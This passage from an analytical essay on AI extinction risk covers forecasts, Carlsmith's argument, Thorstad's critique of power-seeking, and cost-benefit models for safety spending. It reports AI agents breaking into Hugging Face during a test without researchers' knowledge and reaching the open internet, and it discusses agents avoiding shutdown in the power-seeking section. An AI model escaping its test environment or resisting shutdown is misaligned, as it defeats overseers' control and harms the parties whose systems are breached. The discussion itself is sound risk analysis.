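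Other surveys use a much lower threshold. In late 2025, MIT researchers questioned a panel of 272 experts in three rounds. The panel judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel's definition of a catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe enough year of cyberattacks would meet this definition even if nobody died.

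### Superforecasters and individual experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting tournament from the previous section, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, mostly about world politics. Participants spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change one another's minds, but this hardly narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on AI risk. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

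Some individuals now give much higher estimates for a much shorter period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). This is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from current models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

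Hubinger's 10% and the surveyed researchers' 10% cover different periods. Hubinger's is a minimum for one decade, while the survey set no deadline. If the researchers' 10% covers the 74 years to 2100 and the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 1.4% per decade, a seventh of Hubinger's minimum. If instead a risk of 10% per decade lasted until 2100, the total would be 54%. The real gap is wider, because Hubinger counts only the death of everyone, a narrower outcome than the survey's.

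| Asked | Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 12% |
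| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, fourth survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |

### Multiplying the steps

A single number hides the reasons for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to expose them in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which broke the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the same six claims in order to criticise them. In paraphrase, with Carlsmith's original probabilities, they are:

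1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power: 40%.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

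The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method is useful because a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. For example, someone who puts the probability that alignment is difficult at 10%, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, gets 1.3%.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true, and forgetting this leads to double-counting. On Carlsmith's figures, the overall chance that misaligned systems seek power by 2070 is about 13.5%, which already includes the doubts about the first three claims. Putting 13.5% in place of the 65% in the fourth line would count those doubts twice and lower the final answer from 5% to 1%. People make the same mistake when they multiply a survey's 10% by the chance that very powerful AI ever arrives. The researchers who answered 10% had presumably allowed for that already.

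Carlsmith's estimate also covers only disasters caused by misaligned AI. A terrorist could release an engineered virus, or two governments could start a nuclear war by accident, without any misaligned system being involved.

### Why the date matters so much

Whether extinction comes in 2036 or 2090 matters little to a longtermist, because humanity loses nearly all of its future either way, though the later date leaves more time to prevent it. The date matters far more for people alive today. Someone who is 30 now would be 94 in 2090 and would probably have died of something else by then. A child of ten would be 74 and would lose perhaps fifteen years of life, compared with nearly seventy if extinction came in 2036. A reader could therefore accept a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and still find the near-term case weak, if nearly all of that chance fell after 2080.

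Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are the best available guide to the timing of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel forecast when a commercially available system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

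The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects far faster AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The definitions explain some of this gap, since a system could exist inside one company well before anyone sold it cheaply, but they can hardly explain two decades. The more important disagreement is about whether AI is already accelerating its own development. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This estimate was the biggest reason for the new forecast. But METR would not have been surprised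 if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and near the bottom of that range there would be much less acceleration to extrapolate.

The group's forecasts also change a lot. Less than three months earlier, even its most bullish member had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that its forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Forecasters are right to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but nobody should plan as if the latest date were settled.

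### What a good forecasting record proves

If some forecasters have predicted AI progress much better than others, it seems natural to trust them about catastrophe as well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had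 solved hundreds of other important open problems.

This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' dates, but a weaker reason to discount their estimate of the danger. A superforecaster could have reached 0.38%, for example, by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and extinction a 0.76% chance if it did. Raising the first number to 100% would only double the estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after powerful AI arrives, unless the superforecasters thought its arrival very unlikely. A faster arrival could also increase the danger by leaving less time for safety work, but Todd's scores do not measure that.

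The scores are evidence about Carlsmith's first claim, but not about his third, fourth or fifth. Forecasters who were right about mathematics benchmarks could still be wrong about whether AI systems will turn against people. Excitement or fear about AI could even have led them both to predict the benchmarks well and to overestimate the danger.

Forecasts of the catastrophe itself are very hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk for the next decade at 0.4%, another puts it at 10%, and a reader trusts them equally. If the decade passes safely, Bayes' rule shifts the reader's trust only from 50:50 to about 53:47 in favor of the lower forecast. If a catastrophe occurs, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

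### Would AI systems want that much power?

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth claims rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that this argument moves from a modest claim to an extreme one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system would threaten humanity only if it sought power even when that meant permanently disempowering everyone.

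Misalignment alone does not guarantee a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad grants that programs have learned badly wrong goals, but notes that the clearest examples come from very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

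He also addresses a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an AI agent can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or stay on and settle in whichever of three other states it prefers. If the four states are randomly assigned different rewards, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one case out of four, so in the other three the agent does better by staying on. With more states to choose from, an even larger share of possible goals favours avoiding shutdown.

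Thorstad responds by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of, say, 100 states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, 100 of the 103 states are now in Dreamland, so most random goals favour going there. If that prediction is correct, developers can easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. If a clever system would instead see that Dreamland is just shutdown split into more states, then counting states isn't a good way to predict its behaviour. In any case, the goals that training produces aren't random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to harm her.

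This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks mathematics has shown AI takeover to be the default, but it is less effective against a probability of a few per cent. Thorstad asks for evidence that a *wide range* of systems would seek catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith's fourth claim requires only that *some* seek power. If companies deploy thousands of capable systems, a small fraction could be enough, unless people or the other systems stopped them. An argument that fails to prove a danger also leaves open how likely the danger is. Thorstad thinks such an alarming claim should come with a correspondingly strong argument, but someone deciding whether to take precautions might reasonably act on a much weaker one.

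A model can give good answers and still behave badly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*. Models that capable could surely have explained why a break-in was wrong. The incident undermines the inference from GPT-4o's refusal, but it falls far short of Thorstad's extreme claim, because the agents were trying to solve a problem, not to rule anyone.

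### The view that AI is a normal technology

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed thinking of AI as a normal technology, like electricity. They argue that inventions may come quickly, but businesses and governments take decades to reorganise around them, which gives society time to find and fix problems. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates two predictions that people often treat as one. He says that AI has improved very fast, as some predicted, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who said it would transform the world have not yet appeared. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on GDP or employment, but adds that he and most other forecasters expected none by now.

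The argument works best against scenarios in which AI takes over because people have given it control throughout the economy, and less well against dangers that can begin in one place. A terrorist could use AI to cause harm before it is widely adopted, and a system that escapes from a laboratory could be dangerous without already running a large share of the economy.

An AI would still have to get things done in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a lethal virus to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that AI could trick a person into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. His reply addresses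 who would do the lab work, but doesn't show that the virus would work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly leans towards the normal view but does not rule out the alternative. Its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank as a technology of the century, like electricity, and another 35% chance that it would rank higher, alongside agriculture or even the rise of humans. Ranking that high does not imply disaster, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. But the chance that AI will outrank electricity makes that comparison an uncertain basis for feeling safe.

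### Numbers for something that has never happened

Some critics reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade fails that test, because a safe decade, which the forecaster thought most likely, would not disprove it. Boaz Barak also doubts that the probability of distant events can be estimated to better than a factor of ten. If he is right, a stated 10% might as well be 1%, and 0.38% might as well be 0.04%.

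The usual reply is that people must act even without an estimate. Refusing to name a probability does not make it zero, and someone who takes no precautions is acting as if it were small. Although the overall probability can't be tested, researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether models hide their goals, whether safeguards hold, and whether AI helps novices in a laboratory.

The reply is a good argument against complacency, but the estimates are still guesses. It is also stronger for large probabilities than for tiny ones, since an estimated 10% risk is well worth worrying about even if the true figure is 1%. Low estimates may rest on the assumption that governments and companies will take precautions, and any that do can't be used to show that precautions are unnecessary.

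### From a century of risk to one person's next ten years

A chance of catastrophe by 2100 is not yet anybody's chance of dying. The conversion takes two steps. The first is to weight each outcome by the share of people it would kill, which gives *P*, the chance that AI kills a particular person by 2100, assuming she would otherwise live that long. If the risk is the same every year for the remaining 74 years, her risk over the next ten is then

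1 − (1 − *P*)^(10/74).

A low estimate of *P* can be based on the tournament's superforecasters, who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2.13%, including 0.38% for extinction. That leaves about 1.75% for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. If we assume those disasters would kill a fifth of people on average, *P* is 0.38% + (0.2 × 1.75%) = 0.73%, and the ten-year risk is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

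The surveyed researchers' mean of 18.3% gives a high estimate. If half of that risk is extinction, the other half is outcomes that leave people alive, and all of it falls before 2100, then *P* is about 9.2% and the ten-year risk is 1.3%, or 1 in 78.

The risk is probably not spread evenly over the century, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the century's risk falls in the next ten years.

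| | Superforecasters (low) | AI researchers' mean (high) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being killed by 2100 | 0.73% | 9.2% |
| Next ten years, risk spread evenly | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) | 1.3% (1 in 78) |
| Next fifty years, risk spread evenly | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 6% (1 in 16) |
| Next ten years, half of the risk by then | 0.37% (1 in 270) | 4.6% (1 in 22) |

Hubinger directly estimates a more than 1 in 10 chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. That is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' figure for a decade, assuming their risk is spread evenly over time, so no single number can represent expert opinion. Yet even a 1 in 1,000 risk is not negligible by everyday standards. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a slightly higher risk over a decade, and people pay for seat belts and airbags to reduce it.

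## Testing whether prevention pays for citizens alive today

People pay for seat belts and airbags because they are cheap for the amount of risk they remove. Shulman and Thornley ask whether the same is true of protection against global catastrophes. They answer from the perspective of the United States government, using the cost-benefit method its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) assesses AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, so readers interested in AI have to separate out its share.

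### A 1% chance of death in ten years

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Adding these gives 18%, but that counts some centuries twice, because more than one of the disasters could happen. They therefore treat the risks as independent and multiply the chances of avoiding each one:

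1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.

If the risk is the same in every decade, 17% a century is about 1.85% a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so the average person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes during the decade, which lowers the figure for them to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, but with the 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite, it is closer to eight times.

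The nuclear estimate looks too high. It assumes every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although Shulman expects fewer deaths than the quoted average of 5.5 billion. Without nuclear war, the total risk would be 12.7% a century, or 1.35% a decade. The AI estimate may be too low for the coming decade. Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. Nearly all the forecasts in the previous section put powerful AI much earlier than 2120.

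These corrections matter less than one might expect, because the calculation of benefits uses only the amount by which the government can lower the risk, not the 1.85% total. The total matters mainly as an upper limit on that reduction.

### What $400 billion would buy

The package would run for ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate its cost as follows:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
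| --- | --- |
| The Biden administration's 2023 pandemic and biodefence plan, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that checks wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

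They round this up to "less than $400 billion". The AI money would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, research on what happens inside neural networks, and work on rules and institutions.

In return, they expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that cut in five steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 percentage points.
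2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per statistical life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion.

The last step excludes children born during the decade, because the near-term case rests on benefits to people alive today. Those children would make up about a tenth of the population in 2035 but account for a fifth of the years saved, because they would have most of their lives ahead of them. Without them or anybody born later, the benefits still exceed $400 billion.

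The calculation uses deliberately unfavourable inputs. The $7 million figure is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. The calculation also assumes that the whole cost falls at the start and the whole benefit arrives at the end. Even so, the package returns $1.60 for every dollar spent, or $1.30 if only living Americans count. It costs the average American about $1,200 and is worth nearly $2,000 to them.

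Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would raise the benefit-to-cost ratio above 5. If they also use the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the ratio passes 20. They leave out several benefits, such as the lives of foreigners and the prevention of disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

The package does worse if officials put a price on years of healthy life, as health services often do. Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point cut at $412 billion if each year is worth $100,000, which only just covers the cost. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the value would be half that, and the package's benefits would no longer cover its cost. They reply that the $50,000 benchmark has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. They also believe that many of the individual measures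 would still be worth their cost.

A 7% discount rate is current American practice, though it may look absurdly high next to the 1.5% Britain uses for effects on life and health. The Biden administration's 2023 guidance for regulators specified 2%, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Those documents cover regulations, but most of this package is public spending. The budget office's director made the equivalent change for spending programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), which restored 1992 guidelines that set a standard rate of 7%. At 2%, the same cut in risk would be worth about $1.04 trillion.

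### Where the 0.1 points come from

All of these results depend on the package lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and that number is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. This thought experiment explains what the number means but isn't evidence for it. Shulman and Thornley call 1 in 1,000 a low bar and say that a full defence would need more detail than a chapter allows.

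If the total risk is 1.85%, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points means preventing about one catastrophe in 18. The package would break even with a cut of 0.062 points, or about one catastrophe in 30. That is plausible only if the 1.85% estimate is roughly right, which superforecasters would dispute.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.85%, and the chance of extinction at 0.01%. The chance of 5 billion deaths lies between the two. If it is near 0.01%, prevention could not reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

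The preferred estimate of 0.5 points is much more ambitious. The programme would have to prevent more than a quarter of all global catastrophes within ten years, and setting it up would take some of that time.

A rough guess can still be useful if it is as likely to be too low as too high. But people who draw up a package of measures tend to expect it to work, which is a reason to suspect that they overestimate its effect.

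### Most of the money goes to pandemics

Nearly 94% of the itemised cost is for pandemics and only 3% is for AI. Shulman and Thornley have a good defence of the pandemic spending that needs no forecast of unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year. Cutting it by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth

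0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year,

which is slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost.

This strengthens the case for the package, but not for its spending on AI. If ordinary pandemics justify the pandemic spending, the AI spending still needs its own justification, and there has been no AI disaster comparable to COVID-19 from which to estimate a frequency. A package can also pass the test as a whole when some of its parts would fail it.

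Officials also can't value each part separately and add up the results. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. One measure halves the first chance and another halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. The American Economic Association, in a summary of research on catastrophe policy, makes the broader criticism that cost-benefit analyses usually consider one catastrophe at a time, when governments should consider all of them together. Valuing a whole package partly addresses that criticism, but it hides what each part contributes.

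### AI on its own

The figures above are enough to work out how much good the AI money would have to do. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by at least

($10 billion ÷ $646 billion) × 0.1 = 0.0015 percentage points.

That is about 1 chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade, which would save an expected 2,800 American lives for about $30 per American. The table shows the calculation with other assumptions, including the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million.

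| Value of a statistical life, discount rate and people counted | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to justify $400 billion | Cut needed to justify $10 billion for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7 million, 7%, all Americans | $646 billion | 0.062 points | 0.0015 points |
| $7 million, 7%, only those alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points | 0.0019 points |
| $14.2 million, 7%, all Americans | $1.3 trillion | 0.031 points | 0.0008 points |
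| $11.8 million, 3%, all Americans | $1.6 trillion | 0.025 points | 0.0006 points |

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is equivalent to about 1.05% a decade. On that estimate, the AI programme would pay for itself by removing about 1/700 of the risk. It would have to remove a larger share on the lower estimates of superforecasters in the XPT forecasting tournament. Using their forecasts, a value of $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* values removing 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at $8.4 billion to the United States. The programme would then have to remove about 1.2% of the risk to pay for itself, or about 3.5% at a 7% discount rate. These requirements are somewhat too strict, because the $8.4 billion figure is calculated as if every catastrophe killed exactly a tenth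 of humanity. The tournament's AI experts put the risk by 2050 at 5%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.73%, and on their forecast removing 1% of the risk would be worth about $58 billion.

So someone who thinks the danger is fairly small can still favour the spending. But the arithmetic doesn't show that $10 billion would reduce the risk by even 0.0015 points, and no evaluation of a research programme could detect such a small change. The spending could even increase the risk, for example if safety research made companies confident enough to release dangerous systems sooner.

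The break-even figure is also little help in deciding how large the programme should be. Suppose that $10 billion lowered the risk by 0.01 points, but the last $8 billion contributed only 0.0005 points of that reduction. The whole programme would be worth $65 billion, but the last $8 billion would buy only about $3 billion of benefits, so the government should not spend it. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, which suggested that plenty of good projects lacked money. That figure is old, and the case for each further billion weakens as the best projects find funding.

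### Pricing a death that everyone shares

Economists measure the value of a statistical life from small risks that people face separately, such as the extra danger of a job. That value may not apply to an AI catastrophe, because the risk may be larger and everyone shares it, so people would die together.

The size of the risk reduction is the smaller problem for the main calculation, because a cut of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often ask about. The method breaks down with much larger risks. The Harvard Crimson describes Richard Posner's example of Russian roulette, which most people would demand an enormous sum to play, perhaps many billions of dollars. He also thought people find tiny probabilities so hard to grasp that they ignore them and ask for no compensation. The AI programme's break-even cut is only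 about 1 in 117,000 for each American over the decade, so a survey might well find that many people would pay nothing for it. An official would have to decide whether they don't value the cut or have difficulty with small numbers. The economist Charles Jones avoids some of these problems by modelling directly how much people would give up to avoid a large risk, as the next section explains.

The shared nature of the risk is harder to account for. Someone who takes a dangerous job expects her family to survive her and to have the extra wages. In a global catastrophe her children would probably die too, and money left to them would be worthless. The threat to her children suggests that people would pay more than the standard figure, while the worthlessness of the money suggests that some of what they ordinarily pay for is missing. Shulman and Thornley argue for a higher value on different grounds.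 The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter and engineered disease. Whether it applies to AI depends on how the AI kills people.

Some economists have had a more radical worry. Martin Weitzman argued that when extreme losses are likely enough and bad enough, the expected loss can grow without limit and swamp everything else in the analysis. William Nordhaus replied that the argument would have the world spend $10 trillion to avoid a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, according to Bailey, in *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk of Total Destruction?* Shulman and Thornley's method cannot produce such a result, because it gives each life a finite price and counts a finite number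 of people. If the asteroid would kill all 330 million Americans, the method would have the United States pay

330 million × $7 million × (1 ÷ 100 billion) = about $23,000.

### Posner's earlier attempt

Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) illustrates the method with a simple example. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, and a government should compare the yearly cost of protection with that loss. Warning systems and public education easily pass this test. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost too much.

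He used larger numbers for terrorism. In a talk reported by Reason, he imagined a plague that killed 100 million Americans and put the loss at $1 quadrillion: $700 trillion for the lives, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. The research was worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of the attack by 1 in 500,000 ($2 billion divided by $1 quadrillion). The break-even calculation for AI works the same way.

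Posner's book hardly discusses AI. Parson's (2007) review, *The Big One*, notes that Posner set aside superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance, and concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson was persuaded that each of these deserved more attention, but by Posner's separate arguments about each risk. The common framework was thin, and Posner applied it unevenly.

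The Mises Institute, in a hostile review, reports that Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is less than his figure for the deaths of 100 million Americans, and works out at under $100,000 for each person then alive. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, says Posner acknowledged that pricing extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary when there is little evidence of their likelihood. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, took Posner's remarks about terrorism in an online chat to mean that he no longer thought probabilities could handle radical uncertainty.

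Shulman and Thornley are more consistent, since they use one official price for every life and show how the answer changes with other prices. But their probabilities are just as open to criticism, and Posner's critics would say that multiplying a precise price by a guessed probability still produces a guess.

### Why leave it to cost-benefit analysis?

Shulman and Thornley recommend cost-benefit analysis partly because the US government already uses it. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave them too little consideration. Applying the method to catastrophes would extend a familiar procedure to a neglected area. The method is also based on what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it rarely requires them to give up much more than they gain, unlike a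 policy based on the value of future generations.

They also explain why governments have not done this already. A safer world benefits nearly everybody, but anyone who works for it bears a large share of the cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain while few voters know about the danger. The legal requirements for cost-benefit analysis won't change that, because they apply to regulations and not to decisions by Congress about funding. Congress can refuse to fund a programme that passes a cost-benefit test or fund one that fails.

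Others object that the method gives experts too much power. A critical review of Posner's book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004), argues that only political negotiation can settle differences in how people perceive risk. This objection has some force against the 0.1-point estimate, which comes from two authors' judgement rather than from anything citizens said. But voters also need some idea of what a programme costs and might achieve, and a published calculation at least shows them which number they dispute.

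The calculation is also specific to the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million. Even at the British discount rate of 1.5%, a 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth only about £65 billion to Britain, far less than the package's cost of roughly £300 billion. To be worth its cost of about £7.5 billion, the AI programme alone would have to lower the risk by 0.011 points, seven times the American requirement. Smaller and poorer countries would need an even larger reduction.

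Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. On their cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. It would be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost, although each country would still do best if the others paid.

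## Working out how much a purely self-interested society would spend

A cost-benefit test can show whether a package with a fixed price is worth buying, but not how much to spend in total. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks for the best total. He models a society of identical, entirely selfish people. Each cares about her own consumption, meaning the goods and services she enjoys, and about living to consume more later. She gives no weight to her children, strangers or future generations.

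A self-interested person's own contribution would barely change the risk, so the model describes what she would agree to pay if everyone else had to pay the same share.

### The spending rule

Over a first period of about ten years, the person divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and AI safety *x*. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. The chance that it does is δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If she survives, she gets the rest of her life, which is worth *V* to her today. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

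u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*,

where u(*c*) is her satisfaction from consumption. One more dollar for safety costs her the satisfaction that dollar would have bought, u′(*c*). In return the risk falls by −δ′(*x*), and she gains that much more chance of enjoying *V*. At the best level of spending the two are equal, since otherwise she could do better by moving a dollar from one use to the other:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *V*.

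Now multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by u′(*c*) × *c*. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the left side, *x*/*c*, equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and the equation becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*/(u′(*c*) × *c*).

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

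Jones first tries numbers that he considers low. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. He takes a risk of 1% and a responsiveness of 0.01, which is very weak: doubling the spending would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.993%. The rule then gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

For a share this small, *s*/(1 − *s*) and *s* are nearly equal, so the person would give up about 1.8% of her income.

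### The full model

The simple calculation treats responsiveness and risk as fixed, although both change as people spend more. Jones therefore specifies a curve relating risk to spending. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would halve the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would halve what remained of the removable part, and so on.

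He also adjusts the value of life. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger comes in ten years, which cuts the 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting at about 1% a year brings that down to 122. The best share of income then solves

e^(6.93*s*) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − *s*)².

The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, because the model assumes that spending lasts ten years and that each full year of GDP spent halves the removable risk. The last term shrinks as *s* rises because people value each remaining dollar of consumption more when they have fewer of them. Both sides come to about 3 at *s* = 15.8%, so a purely self-interested society would spend 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

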